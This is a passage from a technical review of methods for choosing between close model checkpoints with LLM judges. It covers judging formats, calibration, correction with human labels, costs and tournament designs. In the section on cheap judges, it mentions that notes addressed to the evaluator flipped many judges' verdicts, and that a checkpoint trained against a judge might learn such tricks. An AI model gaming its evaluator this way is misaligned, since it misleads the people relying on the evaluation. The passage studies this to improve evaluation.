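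Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against an outside anchor when there are three candidates or fewer. With three, comparing every pair takes three comparisons per prompt, the same as comparing each candidate with an anchor. They also suggest using a natural baseline where there is one. For a training run, this could be the last checkpoint. Comparing four earlier checkpoints directly with it shows whether any of them is a better choice than the default, but gives much weaker evidence about how the four compare with each other.

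Using several anchors can work better than using one, but perhaps only because it adds more judgments. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) studied WildBench, a benchmark that combines comparisons with three reference models. For pairs of systems less than two points apart, the combined score had a Kendall's tau of 0.46 with human rankings, while the three single references had values of −0.33, 0.00 and −0.43. The study covered only 21 systems, so few pairs were that close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, it found no consistent improvement from mixing references without adding judgments.

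### What tests on whole systems show

Gera and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of judging formats for ranking systems. They had ten language models judge the answers of 63 systems to 500 prompts, using four formats, and compared the resulting rankings with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena.

| Format | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| A score from 0 to 100 | 0.75 |
| One of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good" | 0.74 |
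| Comparison with an anchor, GPT-4-0314 | 0.71 |
| Probability of "yes" to "Is this a good response?" | 0.68 |

Both absolute formats were significantly better than the anchor comparison, except for GPT-4o. They did well despite producing many ties on single prompts. Two systems that tie often can still have clearly different averages over 500 prompts.

This doesn't show that scoring beats direct comparison for close checkpoints. The comparative format used a single anchor, so it had all the problems just described, and it never put two competing systems side by side. The 63 systems also differed widely. The result is good evidence against rejecting absolute scores just because they often tie, and it is also evidence against assuming that every pairwise format will do better.

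Automatic evaluations agree with people much less when systems are close. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu and colleagues checked eight popular automatic evaluations against Chatbot Arena, first on all pairs of systems and then only on pairs with similar scores. They set each evaluation's cut-off for similarity to match the improvements that recent papers typically report.

| Evaluation | Tau, all pairs | Tau, close pairs | Cut-off for close pairs |
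|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.87 | 0.20 | 2 points |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 2 points |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.21 | 2 points |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.5 points |

Without ties, a tau of 0.87 means that the evaluation orders about 93% of pairs as people do, while 0.20 means about 60%. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that agreement with human rankings drops sharply when systems perform similarly.

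Some of this decline would occur even with an unbiased judge. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate of 30% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Ignoring that both systems answer the same prompts, the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 2.3 points, which is larger than a two-point gap. The human ranking is also least certain for systems that are nearly equal. Xu and colleagues don't separate these causes from judge bias, so we can't tell from their results how much adding prompts would help. Their results do show that a benchmark's high overall correlation with human rankings is no reason to trust a two-point gap between checkpoints.

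### A checkpoint chosen on 100 prompts

*Instruct-SkillMix* (Kaur, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a real checkpoint choice in enough detail to test these calculations. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model for 15 epochs, or passes through the training data, and saved a checkpoint after each. On 100 held-out prompts, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compared each checkpoint's answers with reference answers, and the researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest length-corrected win rate. They also ran all 15 checkpoints on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, which shows how the alternatives would have done.

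| Epoch | Win rate on 100 held-out prompts | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.4% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 37.0% | 28.2% |
| 7 | 45.5% | 29.7% |
| 9 | 45.6% | 29.9% |
| 11 (chosen) | 52.8% | 29.8% |
| 13 | 45.6% | 29.4% |
| 14 | 38.5% | 30.4% |
| 15 (last) | 44.1% | 30.8% |

On the held-out prompts, epoch 11 led the next-best checkpoint by 7.2 points. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about five points for each win rate and about seven for the difference between two, before accounting for pairing. By the sign-test formula, a win rate must be at least about 62% to be detected reliably with 100 deciding prompts.

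The lead also came from picking the highest of many noisy results. The last nine checkpoints averaged 44.3% on the held-out prompts. If all nine were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest would typically reach about 52% by luck alone, close to the 52.8% observed.

On AlpacaEval, epoch 11 scored 29.8%, almost exactly the average of the last nine checkpoints (29.7%). The two sets of win rates have a correlation of 0.88 across all 15 epochs, but only 0.11 across the last nine. The 100 prompts were enough to rule out the early checkpoints, including epoch 2, which had the lowest validation loss, but they provided almost no information about which late checkpoint was best.

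Choosing epoch 11 did little harm. The last checkpoint's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was one point higher, which is also within the noise, and the two checkpoints tied at 35.1% without the correction. Some of the disagreement may reflect different kinds of prompts, since the held-out prompts came from the project's own synthetic data. But a team could have kept the last checkpoint and done about as well without judging any of the late ones.

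## Calibration: what scores and stated confidence mean

Researchers use "calibration" for three different properties of LLM judging, and a judge can have one without the others:

- A score means the same level of quality on every prompt, whichever judge gives it.
- A stated preference probability is right that often. Of all the pairs where the judge gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, A is better in 70%.
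- Confidence in the overall result matches how often such results are right. If a team computes 95% intervals for the lead of one checkpoint over another, 95% of them contain the true lead.

### Corrections that keep the order

To calibrate scores, a team collects reference labels for some answers and fits a rule that converts each score into the quality it usually indicates. Most of these rules preserve order, so a higher score converts to a higher value.

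A strictly increasing correction f can't change which of two answers to one prompt scores higher, because if S_A > S_B, then f(S_A) > f(S_B).

It can, however, change which checkpoint has the higher mean. Suppose the labels show that answers scored 0.7 really deserve 0.6, while the other scores are right:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean | Mean after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
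| Checkpoint B | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.675 | 0.675 |

The correction shrinks A's lead on the first prompt from 0.3 to 0.2 and increases B's lead on the second from 0.25 to 0.35, so A has the higher mean score before the correction and B has it after. Each checkpoint still wins one prompt, so the win rate stays at 50%. Calibrating scores therefore matters much more to a team that chooses by mean score than to one that chooses by win rate. The result of the Wilcoxon test can also change, because the test uses the sizes of the leads.

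In practice, calibration does not always preserve the order of scores. Isotonic regression, a common way to fit the calibration rule, can convert neighbouring scores to the same value, which creates ties. A rule that also uses other features of the answer, such as its length, can reverse the order.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tests both kinds of rule. The judge agreed with the labels on 66.3% of untied pairs before correction and 66.5% after isotonic regression. The change probably comes from new ties, which the count excludes. When the rule also used other features, agreement fell to 58.8%, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

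The same paper repeated the test with five judges. Isotonic regression raised the overall correlation with the labels by 23% on average. Recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge's picks captured, fell by 0.3 points. A team that watched only the correlation would think the judge had become much better, although its choices were practically the same. Adding answer length raised recovery by 2.6 points by breaking ties, but lowered agreement on untied pairs by 3.7 points.

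### Squared error under each protocol

Wang and colleagues measured how well a judge's confidence matched human preferences. They turned each judgment into a prediction between 0 and 1 that answer A is better, subtracted the human label and squared the result. The average squared error is lowest when the prediction matches how often people prefer A. If people prefer A in 70% of similar cases, always predicting 0.7 gives an error of 0.21, while predicting 0.5 gives 0.25 and predicting 1 gives 0.30. The error also falls when a judge gets better at telling answers apart, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

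To convert scores into probabilities, the researchers divided the difference between the two mean scores by the expected size of the difference plus its standard deviation, then rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. For the two lightning answers, with means of 8.2 and 7.8, this gives A a 63% chance of being better, compared with 50% using the printed scores, which are both 8.

The table shows GPT-4o's squared error on all 1,814 MT-Bench pairs, including those on which people disagreed. The judge gave no written reasoning.

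| Protocol | Using the printed verdict | Using the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, nine-point scale | 0.145 | 0.097 |
| Pairwise, ties allowed | 0.142 | 0.097 |
| Listwise, direct order | 0.168 | 0.133 |

Pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison did equally well here when the researchers used the probabilities, but on RewardBench pairwise comparison had the lower error, 0.078 against 0.102. Listwise judging had the highest error on MT-Bench, although it was about as accurate as the best pairwise method. On Nectar, using the probabilities lowered the error of direct listwise judging from 0.138 to 0.087, but GPT-4o had also produced the Nectar labels.

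The answers in RM-Bench differ subtly, so its result is a warning for close checkpoints. GPT-4o's direct lists put 70% of pairs in the right order, but the judgments were far too confident. Their squared error was 0.301 with the printed order and 0.267 with the probabilities, both worse than the 0.25 from answering "50%" every time.

The most accurate method isn't always the best calibrated. On RewardBench, adding Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities across both answer orders and then picking a winner greatly improved its accuracy but raised its squared error from 0.240 to 0.265. This method produced a definite winner even when the judge's verdicts in the two orders disagreed. Keeping the combined result as a probability gave nearly the same accuracy and a squared error of 0.222.

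Written reasoning also tends to make GPT-4o overconfident. On MT-Bench, it raised the squared error from 0.097 to 0.115 for scores and to 0.132 for comparisons. But reasoning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's error in comparisons, probably because it made the judge more accurate.

### Asking the judge how sure it is

A team can measure a judge's confidence by the probability it assigns to the token "A" or "B", or ask the judge to state a number. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can be well calibrated on one measure and poorly on the other.

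The usual check groups verdicts by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with how often the judge was right. The average gap is the calibration error. A low error doesn't make the confidence useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that always stating one's overall accuracy gives an error of zero. For example, if a judge is right on 70% of pairs and always reports 70% confidence, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't show which verdicts are more likely to be right.

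Landesberg compared the two sources of confidence on 490 pairs. For stated probabilities, the judge answered "What is the probability that Response A is better than Response B?"

| Probability for A | Stated, average | A actually better | Token, average | A actually better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
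| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The calibration error was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. When the token probability that A was better was close to 1, A was better only 61% of the time. The 0.27 is an average that counts all five probability groups equally. Most token probabilities fell in the top and bottom groups, where the errors were 0.37 and 0.29, so the typical token probability was probably off by more than 0.27.

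Stated probabilities are clearly better, but mostly at the extremes. Between 0.2 and 0.8 they carried almost no information, since A was better in 41%, then 53%, then 46% of cases as the stated probability rose. These percentages are rough because some groups may be small. If close answers mostly get probabilities in this range, the judge's confidence is least useful on close pairs, which matter most when choosing between nearly equal checkpoints.

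*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses token probabilities to measure the judge's preference, averages it over both orders of each pair, and finds that this gives better-calibrated confidence than standard measures. It then keeps only the verdicts confident enough to hold the error rate below a chosen limit. With a limit of 10%, between 9.7% and 9.9% of the accepted verdicts were wrong. This works well for labelling data but is risky for choosing a checkpoint, because discarding uncertain verdicts removes the close pairs, and the remaining win rate describes only the prompts on which the judge was confident.

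A judge can also state a range for a score. In Landesberg's test, the judge's 95% intervals were too narrow, containing the reference label only 74% of the time. Still, their width had a correlation of 0.26 with the quality lost by taking the judge's pick over the best answer, compared with 0.01 for the gap between the judge's top two scores. The spread of five repeated scores did as well as the interval width. Wang and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o's probabilities were more spread out where people disagreed, though the correlations were weak (0.19 to 0.27).

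### Strict and lenient judges

Two judges can agree on which answers are better and still use the scale differently. *FORCE-Bench* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to score the same answers from 0 to 1. Their average scores differed significantly in 18 combinations of task and criterion, and GPT-5.2 was stricter in 14 of them. It scored clarity 0.10 to 0.13 lower on all three tasks. If a team scored two nearly equal checkpoints with different judges, the difference between the judges could easily exceed the real gap between the checkpoints.

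The difference between the two judges' scores varies by criterion, so subtracting a fixed amount doesn't correct it. On accuracy, GPT-5.2's scores were only 0.037 lower, and the two judges ranked the answers almost identically (correlation 0.944). On citations in one task, their rankings were almost unrelated, mainly because nearly every answer scored close to the maximum.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseClawBench*, found that stronger judges generally gave lower scores to the same office work, and they warn against mixing scores from different judges in one leaderboard. The 32 systems stayed in broadly the same order when the judge changed, but the middle of the ranking was unstable. Late checkpoints are more like the systems in the middle than like the best and worst.

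Agreement between judges also doesn't show that either is right. On visual work such as slides and web pages, the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rank correlation of 0.87. People rated 24 of these items, and the correlation between their ratings and Sonnet's scores was −0.26. With so few items the negative sign could be chance, but the two judges clearly agreed with each other much more than Sonnet agreed with people. On 24 text items, the correlation between Sonnet and people was 0.79.

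A team should therefore use one judge for all its checkpoints, and treat a new version of that judge as a different judge. If the old version is no longer available, the team has to rescore the stored answers with the new one.

### What win rates and ranks leave out

Win rates and ranks avoid most of these scale problems because they record only the order. For the same reason, they can't show whether any candidate is good enough to release, since one of five checkpoints will come first even if all five give dangerous medical advice.

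Pairwise win rates can't show progress over time unless the comparison includes an older model. Suppose last month's best checkpoint beat that month's other candidates on 58% of prompts, and this month's best beat its own competitors on 54%. This month's checkpoint could still be much better, because the candidates it was compared with may have improved too. Adding last month's winner to this month's comparison, with answers to the same prompts, shows which of the two is better, but not whether either meets the standard for release.

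To decide whether a model meets a fixed requirement, a team needs scores with a known meaning. Landesberg and Narayan distinguish ranking systems from measuring their absolute level. A judge that scores every answer 0.1 too high still ranks the systems correctly, but it could approve a model that deserves 0.65 when the requirement is 0.70. The team can discover this error only by comparing the judge's scores with labels the team trusts.

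### Correcting a judge with human labels

Adding prompts doesn't remove a judge's bias, so an ordinary confidence interval can be narrow and still miss the true value. In Landesberg and Narayan's tests, 95% intervals based on raw judge scores contained the true average in none of 50 runs, though the "true" values came from GPT-5's labels, not from people. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that uncorrected intervals for win rates between pairs of models also never contained the true value when the judge was substantially biased.

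A small set of human labels can correct this. People compare the answers to a random sample of the prompts, without knowing which checkpoint wrote which, and the judge compares the answers to all of them. The method, called prediction-powered inference, then estimates

people's win rate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other prompts − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge prefers checkpoint A on 57% of 600 prompts. On another 200, the judge prefers A on 60%, but people prefer it on only 52%. With λ = 1, the estimate of how often people prefer A is 52 + (57 − 60) = 49%, so A's lead disappears. With λ = 0.3, it is 52 + 0.3 × (57 − 60), or about 51%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refinement that sets λ from the data, close to 1 for an accurate judge and close to 0 for one that adds no information. *Statistically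 Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that more judged examples then make the estimate more precise without adding bias.

The number of human labels still limits what the team can learn. When two checkpoints are nearly equal and verdicts exclude ties, a judge that is right with probability q can replace at most a fraction (2q − 1)² of the human labels, even with unlimited judged prompts. If one checkpoint is truly better on 55% of prompts, a test using human labels alone needs 617 of them. A judge with 70% accuracy can reduce that to about 520, and one with 90% accuracy to about 220. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a corrected judge can give a more precise estimate than human labels alone if it is accurate enough.

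With 200 human labels out of 800 prompts, the standard error is 3.5 points using the labels alone and 3.3 points after adding a 70% accurate judge. The 95% interval is then about ±6.5 points, too wide to confirm a 5-point lead. With very few labels, the correction can do worse than the labels alone. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* does not report judge statistics with fewer than 15 labels, but comparing nearly equal checkpoints takes hundreds.

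### One correction for several checkpoints

An older method from epidemiology, the Rogan-Gladen correction, tempts teams because they can reuse it. It estimates two accuracies from labelled data: q₁, how often the judge is right when A's answer is better, and q₀, how often it is right when B's is. The corrected win rate is

(judge's win rate for A + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the running example, both accuracies are 70% and the judge's win rate is 52%, so the corrected win rate is 0.22 / 0.40 = 55%, which is the true value. But dividing by 0.40 multiplies the random error by 2.5, and if the team has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from 200 labels, the standard error rises to more than nine points. When the two accuracies are equal, as they are here, the correction also can't change which checkpoint leads.

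The same formula works for pointwise verdicts such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable". A team could save labels by estimating the judge's accuracy on one checkpoint and reusing that estimate for the others, but Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* how this can go wrong.

Suppose 60% of each checkpoint's answers are truly acceptable. The judge accepts 80% of A's acceptable answers and 30% of its unacceptable ones. B's style raises those rates slightly, to 84% and 34%. A's raw acceptance rate is then 60% and B's is 64%. The correction divides by the difference between the two rates, which is 0.5 for both checkpoints, so correcting B's score with A's rates doubles the false 4-point lead to 8 points.

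In Fiedler's test on biology questions, the judge was far better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for one model than for the other, and applying the same correction to both gave a confident result in favour of the worse model. On mathematics questions, the two models were only 0.3 points apart in accuracy, but one judge's uncorrected verdicts gave the worse model a 4.6-point lead. The models came from different developers. A judge probably treats checkpoints of the same model more alike, but when the true lead is small, a small difference in treatment is enough to reverse it. Fiedler warns that near-ties remain fragile even when the judge seems equally good on both models.

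It is safer to label some answers from every finalist and check whether each finalist's corrected scores are right on average. Landesberg and Narayan recommend this check especially when the differences are small. In their benchmark, a correction fitted to one model's answers worked for a copy of that model, a larger model and one with a different prompt. It did not work for a deliberately unhelpful model, where the average error was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. When only 5% of the answers had labels, uncertainty about the correction made up about 90% of the total variance, so judging more answers would have added almost no precision.

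## Cost and staged selection

The cost of judging depends on how many calls a team makes and how much text the judge reads and writes in each. Comparing every pair quickly gets expensive as the number of candidates grows, but with only two left it costs little more than scoring each one separately. Many teams therefore start with a cheaper protocol and save the more expensive one for the last few checkpoints.

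### Calls and answer tokens

Suppose K checkpoints each answer N prompts, with L tokens per answer. The table gives the formulas, then the totals for 800 prompts and 500-token answers. Listwise judging uses one call per prompt for each of m shuffles.

| Protocol | Calls | Answer tokens read | Five checkpoints | Two finalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | KN | KNL | 4,000 calls, 2 million tokens | 1,600 calls, 0.8 million tokens |
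| All pairs, both orders | K(K − 1)N | 2K(K − 1)NL | 16,000 calls, 16 million tokens | 1,600 calls, 1.6 million tokens |
| Lists, m shuffles | mN | mKNL | 4,000 calls, 10 million tokens (m = 5) | Same as pairs (m = 2) |

Comparing all pairs of K checkpoints takes 2(K − 1) times as many answer tokens as scoring them. That is 18 times as many for ten checkpoints and eight times for five. For two finalists, comparison takes only twice as many tokens and the same number of calls.

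Using one random order per prompt halves the calls and tokens needed for pairwise judging. It saves more for listwise judging, which then needs 800 calls and 2 million tokens to cover all five checkpoints. Pointwise scoring uses the same number of tokens but five times as many calls.

*Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) compared listwise and pairwise rankings of 15 test instances by an LLM judge. Ranking them in one list took 98 seconds and cost $0.02, while 105 pairwise comparisons took 42 minutes and cost $0.47. The two rankings correlated almost equally well with the reference ranking, at 0.86 and 0.85. But the researchers had selected test instances that would expose errors, so these instances were probably easier to rank than answers from late checkpoints.

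### Rubrics, reasoning and cached prompts

Every call also contains the instructions, the rubric and the question, which narrows the gap in token use between pairwise and pointwise judging. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports a round-robin test in which the six comparisons per prompt contained three times as many answers as the four separate scores, but used only 2.4 times as many tokens in total with GPT-4.1-mini (478,549 against 199,087) and 2.1 times as many with GPT-5.

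Output tokens affect cost more than input tokens because providers charge more for them. *SEAL* (2026), a paper on comparing models when benchmark scores have reached their ceiling, assumes $2 per million input tokens and $17 per million output tokens. The next table applies those prices to the five checkpoints, with 500 tokens of rubric and question in each call.

| Protocol | Ten-token verdict | 3,000 tokens of reasoning |
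|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | $9 | $212 |
| All pairs, both orders | $51 | $864 |
| Five shuffled lists | $25 | $228 |

With a short verdict, listwise judging costs almost three times as much as pointwise scoring. With long reasoning, the two cost nearly the same, because most of the cost comes from what the judge writes rather than what it reads. For two finalists, pairwise and pointwise judging with long reasoning both cost about $85, within $2 of each other. These figures assume that a judge reasons equally long about one answer and about five, which probably makes listwise judging look cheaper than it is.

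A team should check that this spending improves the judging. Landesberg had a judge score answers to 300 prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning increased the output from 6 tokens to 287 and lowered accuracy from 39% to 35%. The drop may be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. Like the earlier tests of prompted reasoning, this one provides little evidence about reasoning models.

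Caching lowers the cost of repeated instructions because many providers charge less for the beginning of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), assessing each criterion separately took 4.9 times as many requests as assessing the whole rubric at once. It cost 1.82 times as much with caching and would have cost 2.36 times as much without it. A team can benefit from caching by putting the fixed rubric before the question and answers.

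### Adding a checkpoint later

If the team adds a sixth checkpoint after judging, it can still use the pointwise scores and pairwise verdicts on the first five. Scoring the new one takes 800 calls. Comparing it with all five in both orders takes 8,000 calls and 8 million tokens, but comparing it only with the current leader takes 1,600 calls and 1.6 million tokens. Listwise rankings are the hardest to extend because the team has to rank every list again. Five new shuffles of six answers take 4,000 calls and 12 million tokens, more than the original ranking.

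A team that compares every new checkpoint with the current leader never needs a full round robin. But one unlucky result can remove the best checkpoint, so it's worth keeping the answers from checkpoints that lost narrowly.

### Cheaper judges

A less accurate judge can be better value. By the earlier formula, a judge with 65% accuracy needs about 1.8 times as many prompts as one with 70%. If each call costs a sixteenth as much, judging still costs about a ninth as much in total. However, the team has to generate more answers, and using more prompts doesn't remove any bias in the cheaper judge.

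Decision models, a recent type of cheap judge, return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts without writing any text. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested 14 of them. Five did not differ significantly from GPT-5.6 (without reasoning) on any of the five tests that involved comparing pairs or picking the best of four answers. On RM-Bench, which tests subtle differences, the two strongest decision models overall scored 86.4% and 86.8%, against 88.4% for GPT-5.6.

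The savings were largest when each prompt had many answers. GPT-5.6 wrote one reference answer per prompt, and a decision model called Jev checked 16 answers against it. Judging a prompt this way cost $0.0051, compared with $0.0827 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and $0.1308 for Claude Opus 5.5. For 800 prompts, that is about $4 with Jev, $66 with GPT-5.6 and $105 with Opus. Jev's top-ranked answer was correct on 90.8% of prompts, GPT-5.6's on 91.2% and Opus's on 94.6%.

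Those questions had a single right answer, so one reference could settle all 16 cases. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, the scores of the two strongest decision models fell from about 87% without a reference to 82% and 79% with one. A reference also helps little when two checkpoints are both correct and differ in clarity.

Two weaknesses matter when checkpoints differ in style. Most of the decision models lost 15 to 33 points of accuracy when the worse answer was more elaborate, compared with 11 for GPT-5.6 and 13 for Jev. Nine of the 14, including Jev, also reversed 17% to 49% of their correct verdicts when the worse answer ended with a note addressed to the evaluator. Ordinary checkpoints won't usually write such notes, but one trained against a judge might have learned to do something similar.

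A team can accept a cheap judge's confident verdicts and send the rest to a stronger judge. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a confidence threshold of 0.9 would accept 3,744 verdicts and escalate 1,106, or 23%. Subramanian matched Opus's 91.7% accuracy on LLMBar by escalating 17% of the pairs. On JudgeBench, escalating 60% still left accuracy two points below Opus's.

Results for close checkpoints will probably look more like those on JudgeBench, because a well-calibrated judge should be unsure about most of the checkpoints' answers. If the team uses scores and escalates one checkpoint's answer to a prompt, it should also escalate the other checkpoints' answers to that prompt, because the two judges may differ in strictness.

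### Where extra calls help

Scoring an answer several times reduces the judge's randomness, but doing this for every answer is expensive. Landesberg simulated a cheaper rule on 500 prompts with four answers each:

1. Score each answer once, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. If the top answer leads by at least 0.10, choose it.
3. Otherwise, rescore only the top two until the lead reaches 0.10 or each has three scores.

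| Method | Calls per prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 4.0 | 48.4% |
| Extra scores for the top two | 7.7 | 51.0% |
| Five scores per answer | 20.0 | 51.4% |

The rule achieved 87% of the gain from full rescoring with 23% of the extra calls. But it hardly adapted to the prompt. It allows at most eight calls for four answers and used 7.7 on average, because the first scores almost always tied at the top. Nearly all of the saving came from ignoring the bottom two answers. The gain is also small, at 13 prompts out of 500.

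*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) allocates calls more finely, giving more to answers whose scores vary more. The method first scores every answer a few times to estimate the variance of its scores. It then repeatedly rescores the answer with the highest ratio of variance to number of scores so far, so an answer with four times the variance of another gets about four times as many scores. On human-rated data, the method reached the same worst-case error as the closest practical alternatives with almost half as many calls.

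A team choosing a checkpoint cares about the average, so the best number of scores to collect for each answer is proportional to the standard deviation of that answer's scores, not the variance. An answer with four times the variance of another should get only twice as many scores. Worst-case error is a sensible target if every answer's score matters.

New prompts are usually a better use of judge calls than repeats. Let V_prompt be the variance between prompts in the true difference between two checkpoints' answers, and V_judge the variance of the judge's error. With N prompts and r judgments of each, the average difference has a variance of

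(V_prompt + V_judge / r) / N

If the total number of judgments is fixed at B = rN, where N is the number of prompts and r is the number of judgments per prompt, the variance is (rV_prompt + V_judge) / B. This is lowest when r = 1, because judging a new prompt helps average out both prompt and judge noise, while repeating a judgment only helps average out judge noise.

Repeats make sense when new prompts are scarce or answers are expensive to generate. The best number of judgments per prompt is then

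r = √[(V_judge / V_prompt) × (cost of generating the answers / cost of judging them once)]

If the two variances are equal and generating the answers costs four times as much as judging them, two judgments per prompt are best. This formula does not account for position bias, which is a separate reason to judge each pair of answers in both orders.

### Sparse comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

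A team can also save calls by judging only some of the pairs and inferring the rest. The Bradley-Terry model gives each checkpoint a strength s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

Two checkpoints with equal strengths each win half the time, and a checkpoint that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time. A fitting program finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. Only differences between strengths matter, so the program can fix one strength at zero.

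Suppose A beats B on 55% of prompts, B beats C on 55%, and the team never compares A with C. Each lead is about 0.2, so A's lead over C is about 0.4, and the model predicts that A would win 60% of the time. The prediction is wrong if the judge's preferences are circular, or if A and C differ in a way that matters only when they appear side by side.

The comparisons also have to connect all the checkpoints. If a team compares A only with B, and C only with D, nothing links the two pairs. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) warns that estimates can become unstable when the connections are few or weak. If a checkpoint wins or loses every comparison, its best-fitting strength is infinite. In *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024), Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues prevent this by adding a small fraction of a win to both sides of each comparison.

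One study tested how many comparisons a judge can skip, using 100 news articles with 16 summaries each. Small open models judged random subsets of the 240 possible comparisons per article, counting both orders of each pair. The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings for two of the judges.

| Judge | 48 comparisons, win rate | 48, Bradley-Terry | 48, Bradley-Terry with probabilities | All 240, with probabilities |
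|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-11B | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

A fifth of the comparisons was nearly enough, mainly because this version of the model used the judge's probabilities. If the judge gives A a 70% chance of being better, A gets 0.7 of a win and B gets 0.3. With plain verdicts, the model did only slightly better than the win rate. For a set of over a thousand stories, about 2% of the comparisons was enough.

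Liusie and colleagues also tried judging each pair in only one order and correcting for the judge's average position bias. For the same number of calls, this did about as well as judging both orders, because it covered more pairs.

More comparisons don't make up for a weak judge. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, most judges needed only 10 to 15 comparisons per exam question to reach about 95% of the correlation with true difficulty that they reached with 40. On one of the two exams, going from five comparisons to 40 raised the best judge's correlation from 0.38 to 0.42 and the weakest judge's from 0.16 to 0.17.

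These large savings depend on having many candidates, and five checkpoints have only ten pairs. When there are many pairs, one way to choose among them is a Swiss-style tournament, which matches candidates with similar records. *SABER-Math* (2026) uses one to rank search results, on the grounds that close comparisons are the most informative. Xu and colleagues, in their work on non-transitivity, place each new model by comparing it with roughly log₂ s of the s models already ranked. For five checkpoints, that means six pairs instead of ten.

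Knockout brackets are riskier than comparing every pair. With eight candidates, a bracket needs seven comparisons per prompt instead of 28, but if the judge picks the better answer 60% of the time, the best answer wins all three rounds only 22% of the time.

With five checkpoints, it is better to judge only some of the pairs on each prompt. If the team judges two of the ten pairs per prompt, in both orders, and rotates the pairs across prompts, each pair is judged on 160 prompts. This takes 3,200 calls and 3.2 million answer tokens, a fifth of what judging every pair on every prompt would take.

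This is enough to find the weak checkpoints but not to choose between the best two. When K checkpoints are nearly equal and every verdict is independent, a balanced round robin needs K − 1 times as many comparisons to measure the gap between two of them as precisely as comparing only those two would. With five checkpoints, using every comparison on the two finalists would therefore give four times as much information about the gap between them. The gain is this large only if the team has new prompts on which to compare them.

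### The Meta AI study

*Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking* (Xu, Li and Salas, 2026) addresses almost exactly the problem of choosing between close checkpoints. The candidates were fine-tuned variants of one model that answers questions about images. The dataset had about 2,400 image-question samples, many with text in the image or in several languages.

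The judge's rubric covers relevance, accuracy, clarity, the handling of requests that the image can't support, and hallucinations. Being grounded in the image counts for more than style. The selection has up to four stages:

1. The judge scores every checkpoint's answers separately, and the team drops the clearly worse checkpoints.
2. The judge ranks the remaining answers in lists of four to six, which the team converts into Borda points.
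3. The judge compares the closest candidates in pairs.
4. People check a small number of cases where confidence is still low.

Selection stops after the listwise stage if one checkpoint is clearly ahead. To measure confidence, the researchers repeatedly drew subsets of 500 to 800 samples and counted how often one checkpoint beat another.

| Measure | Pointwise | Listwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
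| Top-1 consistency | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Standard deviation of score | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| Confidence that A beats B | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Top-1 consistency appears to be the share of subsets on which the same checkpoint came first. The lists also gave larger leads between individual checkpoints, named here by their training step:

| Comparison | Win rate from scores | Win rate from lists |
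|---|---|---|
| 2,000 against 8,000 | 54% | 63% |
| 2,000 against 12,000 | 57% | 69% |
| 8,000 against 12,000 | 52% | 60% |

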